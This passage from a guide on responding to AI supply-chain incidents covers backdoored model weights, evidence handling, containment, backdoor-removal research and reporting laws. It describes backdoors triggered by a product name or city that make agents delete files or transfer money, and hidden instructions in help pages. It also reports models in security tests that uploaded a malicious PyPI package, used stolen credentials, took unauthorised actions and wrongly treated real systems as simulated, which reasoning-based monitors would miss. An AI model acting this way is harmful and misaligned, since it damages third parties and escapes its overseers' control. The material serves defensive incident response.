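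The major supply-chain incidents of 2026 mostly support the general approach. The LiteLLM attacks were ordinary credential theft, and responders had to take the same steps as for any compromised Python library. The framework's Capital One playbook also supports this approach, because it is included in a set of AI playbooks but contains no AI-specific steps.

This evidence, though, is skewed toward attacks that are easy to notice. The March LiteLLM malware crashed a computer, while a backdoor in a model's weights might go unnoticed for years. The lack of well-documented backdoor incidents is therefore a poor reason not to plan for one. A general malware plan would be of little use against a backdoor, since there would be no malicious program to remove and possibly no clean version to restore.

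The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OWASP and the AI Safety Institute both intend their documents to extend ordinary incident response, not replace it, and the Coalition for Secure AI leaves general response to existing guides such as NIST's. So the help-desk company should keep one general plan, with the same people in charge and the same contact list, and add short instructions for incidents in which the model's behaviour is the problem.

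| Incident | Starting point | Addition for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM release | General plan for malware and stolen credentials | OWASP's package steps, plus the AI provider's keys |
| Pickle file that runs an attacker's program | General malware plan | A search for other copies of the model |
| Hidden instructions in a help page | Coalition for Secure AI's prompt injection playbook | A search for past answers that used the page |
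| Backdoor in the model's weights | In-Q-Tel's short-term containment plan | OWASP's recovery options and a list of related models |
| Breach at the hosted model's provider | OWASP's chapter on model providers | A substitute model or a person to answer questions |

If the company has time for only one exercise, it should practise for a malicious package release, because this happened to LiteLLM twice in seven months. The organiser could secretly choose a harmless package that one build machine installed last month, announce that it was malicious, and see whether the team finds the machine and lists all its keys.

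## Preserving evidence, containing, recovering and reporting

Suppose an employee asks the help-desk assistant about a docking station and gets a link to a fake password page. Staff find the same link in two more answers, both about that docking station. The model may have a backdoor, but a tampered help page or chat template could produce the same link. The table outlines the company's response and why each step is harder than with a malicious package.

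| Step | What the company does | Why it is harder with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Save evidence | Copies the exact inputs, raw answers, model file and index | The text the model received disappears unless somebody logged it |
| Find the cause | Replays the saved inputs, changing one part at a time | The same input can produce different answers |
| Contain | Moves questions elsewhere and revokes the model's tool access | A harmful answer looks like any other network traffic |
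| Recover | Replaces, retrains or edits the model | There is no faulty line to correct, and no test proves that a backdoor is gone |
| Report | Tells users, suppliers and any authority the law names | Several organisations each hold part of the evidence |

Without waiting for this procedure, the company should replace any passwords typed into the fake page and block the page's address on its network.

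### What to save first

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. But employees would keep receiving the link while staff copied files, so the company should first replace the chat window with a notice to phone the help desk. It should leave the model server running, because a restart would clear its memory.

Investigators normally collect the evidence that will disappear soonest first. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes such an order for AI systems. The table applies it to the assistant.

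| Evidence | When it disappears | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's working memory on the graphics processor | Within or between requests | Usually unrecoverable without tools installed beforehand |
| The full text the model received, including hidden instructions and help pages | When the request ends, unless logged | Model server's log |
| Tool calls in transit | When the call ends | Network capture, if it was running |
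| Raw answers, settings and user names | When the company deletes old logs | LiteLLM and server logs |
| Document index | At the next edit | Copy of the index and the nightly page lists |
| Saved records of tool calls | When the company deletes them | Agent software and tool server |
| Model file and chat template | When somebody replaces them | The server |
| Fine-tuning data | Last of all | The fine-tuner |

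As the last row illustrates, the victim usually cannot obtain the most durable evidence, which could best explain a poisoned model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this an inversion.

A raw answer means the text as the model produced it, before any filter removed links or changed the layout. The company should also record the llama.cpp version, its start-up options and the random seed if there is one. These commands copy the assistant's folder and hash every file in it:

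```
cp -a /srv/helpdesk /evidence/case-17
find /evidence/case-17 -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z \
  | xargs -0 sha256sum > /evidence/case-17.sha256
```

The company can then compare the model's hash with the approved one in its AIBOM. A mismatch would suggest that somebody replaced the file on the server, which is an ordinary break-in. If the hashes match, any backdoor was already in the file when the company approved it.

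The saved conversations will contain personal details. Meghnagi and colleagues advise treating such logs as sensitive archives, with strict access controls and a fixed retention period. They point out that a log the company had no right to keep is useless in an investigation.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the answer

If an engineer repeats the docking-station question as a natural first test, a clean answer proves little, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists several other sources of variation, including changed documents, different tool results and server load. Fixing the random seed controls only the random choice of words.

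A model can give different answers to the same question even when its temperature, the setting for randomness, is zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test that sent a model one question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

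The cause was other users' requests, which the server processes in the same batch. The size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. As in training, this causes tiny rounding differences, and one of them can change which word scores highest. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (November 2026) still describes this as a problem.

Thinking Machines wrote replacement software that adds in a fixed order, and all 1,000 answers then matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the same set of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The help-desk company could use such software to make the reruns in its investigation repeatable, but they might not reproduce the original event, which happened on a server with a different load.

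The company therefore needs many runs. If the backdoor works in a share p of attempts, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a backdoor work at least once, responders need 29 runs if it works 10% of the time and 299 if it works 1% of the time. Ten runs would miss the 10% backdoor about 35% of the time.

Repeated runs can also locate the cause. Staff replay the saved input 50 times on an isolated copy of the system, then change one part of the copy and repeat. They use the recorded tool results instead of calling the real tools. The results below are invented.

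| What staff changed | Runs with the fake link |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41 of 50 |
| Removed the retrieved help page | 40 of 50 |
| Used the base model's original chat template | 42 of 50 |
| Replaced the docking station's name | 0 of 50 |
| Used the base model instead of the fine-tune | 0 of 50 |

These results would point to a backdoor in the fine-tune, with the product name as the trigger. If removing the help page had stopped the link from appearing, the page could have contained either a malicious instruction or the trigger, and staff would have to test those separately. They should also consider that there may have been no attack, since a model can invent a web address that a criminal later registers.

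### Evidence that only the provider has

If the link came from the hosted model, the company could save only the question, the answer, the time and the model's name. Only the provider's logs record which version produced the answer and which filters or hidden instructions applied.

Testing the hosted model afterwards is weaker evidence than testing the GGUF file, because the provider may have changed the model without changing its name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also reports that answers occasionally diverged across thousands of requests to OpenAI's interface, even with fixed seeds.

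Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose that providers supply a timestamped proof linking each answer to the exact model version and settings that produced it. No standard exists for such proofs or for requesting evidence from a provider. The company should write to the provider on the day of the incident, give the request numbers and times, and ask it to keep the matching logs. A contract term agreed beforehand would make a useful reply more likely.

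The final report should grade each finding by the evidence behind it. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case about a financial adviser's AI assistant, the model's provider has high confidence in the cause, the firm using it has medium confidence and an outside regulator has low confidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their method on real investigations.

### Four ways to contain the model

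Taking the assistant offline is the safest option, but employees then have to phone for help with every password or laptop problem. Each alternative stops one kind of harm.

| Measure | What it stops | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go back to an earlier model | Behaviour that came with the latest version | Loss of later improvements | The earlier version has the same backdoor |
| Disable tools | Harmful changes to tickets | Staff update tickets by hand | The model can still show employees a fake link |
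| Isolate memory | False notes that affect later conversations | The assistant forgets earlier requests | The problem is in the weights, or the attacker plants the notes again |
| Switch to another provider or model | Behaviour in the suspect weights | Fees, new tests and more data leaving the company | A tampered help page misleads the new model too |

Going back to an earlier version, the standard response to a bad software release, is risky here because every version has the backdoor if the fine-tuner used the poisoned dataset from the start. The company should compare the dates in its old AIBOMs with the date of the poisoning, if known, and replay the saved question on the older file.

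Disabling tools is the fastest measure if the company has prepared for it. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend being able to revoke an agent's access to one service within minutes, without reinstalling the whole application. The help-desk company can do this by cancelling the access key for the ticket server. Staff need to clear the assistant's memory only if it keeps notes between conversations, and they should copy those notes first.

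If staff suspect a backdoor in the GGUF file, the best combination is probably to cancel the ticket key and change LiteLLM's settings to send all questions to the hosted model. They should first run the saved questions through the hosted model with the current document index, to check that the index isn't the cause. They also need to confirm that the company may send routine employee questions to an outside provider.

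Containment must also cover what the model has already written. The fake link may be in old tickets, where employees could click it weeks later. If the company uses past answers to train its next model, it should remove those containing the link, or the new model may learn the same behaviour.

### Why nobody can patch the weights line by line

A programmer who finds the malicious line in a LiteLLM release can delete it without changing anything else. But no single weight among the 8 billion in the assistant's model represents the docking station or the fake link. Each answer depends on billions of weights, which also affect many other answers.

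Researchers can still edit a behaviour out if they know what triggers it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a backdoor largely corresponds to a single direction in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Their method has three main steps:

1. Run the model on prompts with and without the trigger. The difference between the average activations gives the backdoor direction, b.
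2. Compare answers that refuse harmful requests with answers that comply. This gives four directions associated with refusal.
3. In most of the model's layers, change the weights so that they no longer write anything along b, while leaving the refusal directions alone.

For a matrix of weights W, the edit is:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) ÷ ‖u‖²

Here, u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions. After the edit, bᵀW′ equals zero. The third step needs this precaution because the backdoor and refusal directions overlap, and removing b alone made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

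The method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences tested, and reduced it to zero for backdoors that inserted malicious code. But Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker could only add training examples. A malicious fine-tuner controls the whole training process and could try to make the backdoor harder to remove. The help-desk company would also need the uncompressed fine-tuned model, and would have to compress it again after editing it.

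### Whether further training removes a backdoor

If nobody knows the trigger, a defender can train the model further and hope that the backdoor disappears. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested an indirect version of this in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a model about the size of the assistant's. They planted backdoors that made an agent delete files or transfer money, for example, when it encountered a certain city or language. They then acted as a defender who didn't know about them:

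1. They trained in a second backdoor with a trigger they had chosen.
2. They trained the model to behave normally when that second trigger appeared.

The first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest survived fully or partly, or their triggers began to set off the defender's chosen action. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

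That is a good result for a defender who doesn't know the trigger, but five of the 40 models were still noticeably dangerous. Backdoors also survived the first step more often when the attacker had planted several together. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in the internal activations of even a model that behaved normally again.

The researchers could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoor and knew its trigger. The help-desk company would not know the trigger, so it could not tell whether its own model was one of the 35 or one of the five.

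Machine unlearning, a group of methods for removing the effect of particular training data, has a similar record. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term, cites tests in which these methods often failed to remove behaviour caused by poisoned examples. *SoK* (2025), a survey, concludes that a common family of methods often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, and that harmless further training can bring it back. A company that used unlearning to remove a backdoor might therefore restore it by later fine-tuning the model on new help-desk conversations.

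Unlearning also depends on finding the poisoned data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods deteriorate quickly when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Retraining has the same weakness, because the new model will also be trained on any poisoned examples the defender missed.

### When to retrain from a trusted copy

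If nobody knows the trigger, or if the model can do serious damage, the company should retrain or replace the model rather than rely on an edited version that passes its tests.

| Situation | Repair | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger is known, and a new model will take weeks | Edit or further training, as a temporary measure | A second trigger |
| The fine-tuning data is poisoned, and the base model is trusted | Repeat the fine-tuning from the base model with clean data | Poisoned examples that nobody found |
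| The base model is suspect | Switch to an unrelated base model | The two may share training data |
| Nobody knows the source | Replace the model and examine the index and template | The real cause may still be in the system |

A trusted copy must predate the poisoning, and the company needs a hash or signature from that time to identify it. Many companies can afford to repeat a fine-tune, since it uses a small dataset and starts from finished weights. They cannot afford to retrain the base model, so if it contains a backdoor, they have to choose another model.

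Any repair can change the model's answers to unrelated questions, so Meghnagi and colleagues recommend running a fixed set of attacks and ordinary questions before the model returns to use. The help-desk company should add the saved docking-station questions to that set, compute the new file's hash and issue a new AIBOM. It can then start by sending a small share of questions to the local model, with a person reading the answers.

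### Models that broke into real systems during tests

An incident can also begin with an AI system that no outsider has compromised. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face, the AI developer Anthropic began reviewing old security tests of its Claude models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in three incidents. The models were told to find a secret on a fictional company's machines and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

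In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions that named a nonexistent Python package. It created a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI. The package was available for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and it ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The model used credentials from that scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.

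None of the three victims had reported a break-in, and the two that Anthropic reached first had not noticed one. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic found the incidents within a day of starting its review, so it could have found them much earlier if it had checked its transcripts or network logs during the tests. It notified the organisations three days after finding the incidents.

The first review covered about 141,000 test runs but missed an incident from January. Anthropic says in a later assessment that it found this incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected 9.2 million by looking for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

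The assessment also shows why investigators shouldn't accept a model's explanation of its actions. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models had written that everything around them was simulated. It later concluded that Mythos 5 had ignored strong evidence to the contrary. One new type of monitor relies on a model's written reasoning and would have missed the PyPI case for the same reason. A company that runs agents should also monitor what they do, including new accounts, uploads and connections to unfamiliar addresses.

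An internal research model stopped its attack after it identified the target as real. When Anthropic restarted it from the same point, the model continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

Keeping agents off the internet would have prevented these four incidents, but a test may need a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

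### The Medicare breach and the email nobody read

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how slowly a warning can reach the people who need it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

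| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
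| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on September 24. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that it should have responded better.

The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and the agency apparently didn't notice it. The next longest delay, at least 29 days, was between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

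The email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread until the daily check almost 36 hours later. OpenAI had described a "security vulnerability", and the agency's staff spent several days confirming that the flaw was real. They might have escalated the email sooner if OpenAI had begun by stating that a break-in had already happened. OpenAI did include useful details, such as the test file its model had created on the server, and wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

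A company that has to send such a warning should phone as well as write, give the time and the addresses involved, and ask for confirmation that someone has read it. The help-desk company may also receive such warnings, so if its security contact is a shared inbox, someone has to read it every day, including weekends.

### Who has to report, and how quickly

Four recent laws set deadlines for reporting incidents involving software or AI.

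| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14; since September 11, 2026 | Attackers exploit a flaw in a manufacturer's product, or a severe incident affects its security | Early warning in 24 hours and details in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix for a flaw, or one month after the details for an incident | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
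| EU AI Act, Article 73; high-risk rules start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products | A high-risk system causes a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
| California SB 53; since January 1, 2026 | A critical safety incident involving a frontier model, such as a death or injury after its developer loses control of it | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
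| New York RAISE Act; from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident involving a large developer's frontier model | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its start date depends on the high-risk rules. Meghnagi and colleagues, writing in August 2026, present it as part of a framework becoming operational that year, but the EU had postponed those rules a few weeks earlier. Once the duty applies, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before telling the authorities, so an engineer who replaces a faulty model before then could break the law.

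The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours, but it doesn't require them to keep an SBOM until December 2027. A manufacturer without an SBOM may struggle to find out in time which of its products contain the flawed component.

The help-desk company probably has none of these four duties, because it neither sells the assistant nor develops frontier models. It is more likely to have a duty under data protection law. If it is in the EU and the fake page collected employees' passwords, it may have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

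The four laws also don't clearly cover cases like the Medicare breach. The agent was an internal system, not a high-risk product on the EU market, and no one was reported injured, so neither Article 73 nor the main triggers in SB 53 would clearly apply. The four laws don't clearly require a developer to notify the victim when its agent breaks into someone else's computer, though other laws or contracts may.

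### Voluntary reports and what hinders them

The help-desk company should consider voluntarily reporting the backdoor to Hugging Face, which can disable the file, and to the fine-tuner and the uploader, since these reports would be the most useful. If the fine-tuner or the uploader planted the backdoor, a warning could prompt them to delete evidence, so the company should save copies of their pages and contact Hugging Face before warning either of them.

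Two other channels, the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS, serve a wider audience. The database collects public reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from news coverage, and suits incidents that are already public. Anyone can submit a report. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, accepts case studies of attackers' methods, and MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing incidents confidentially. Neither channel is an emergency service, so reporting to them doesn't replace directly warning people who use the model.

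Companies have several reasons not to disclose incidents. The logs contain employees' questions and perhaps trade secrets. Lawyers may worry that a report will be read as an admission of fault, and publishing a trigger would let others misuse copies of the model still in use. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI incident but initially withheld the others to protect the organisations involved.

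The company can avoid much of this by reporting facts about the model and leaving out the conversations:

- the model's identifier, revision and hash
- the base model and dataset, if known
- the dates when staff first and last saw the behaviour
- what the model did, and how often it did so in the replay tests
- a person to contact, who can give the trigger to verified investigators

The AIBOM already contains most of the first two items. Another company could search its own inventories for the hash the same day, then look for other models trained on the same dataset.
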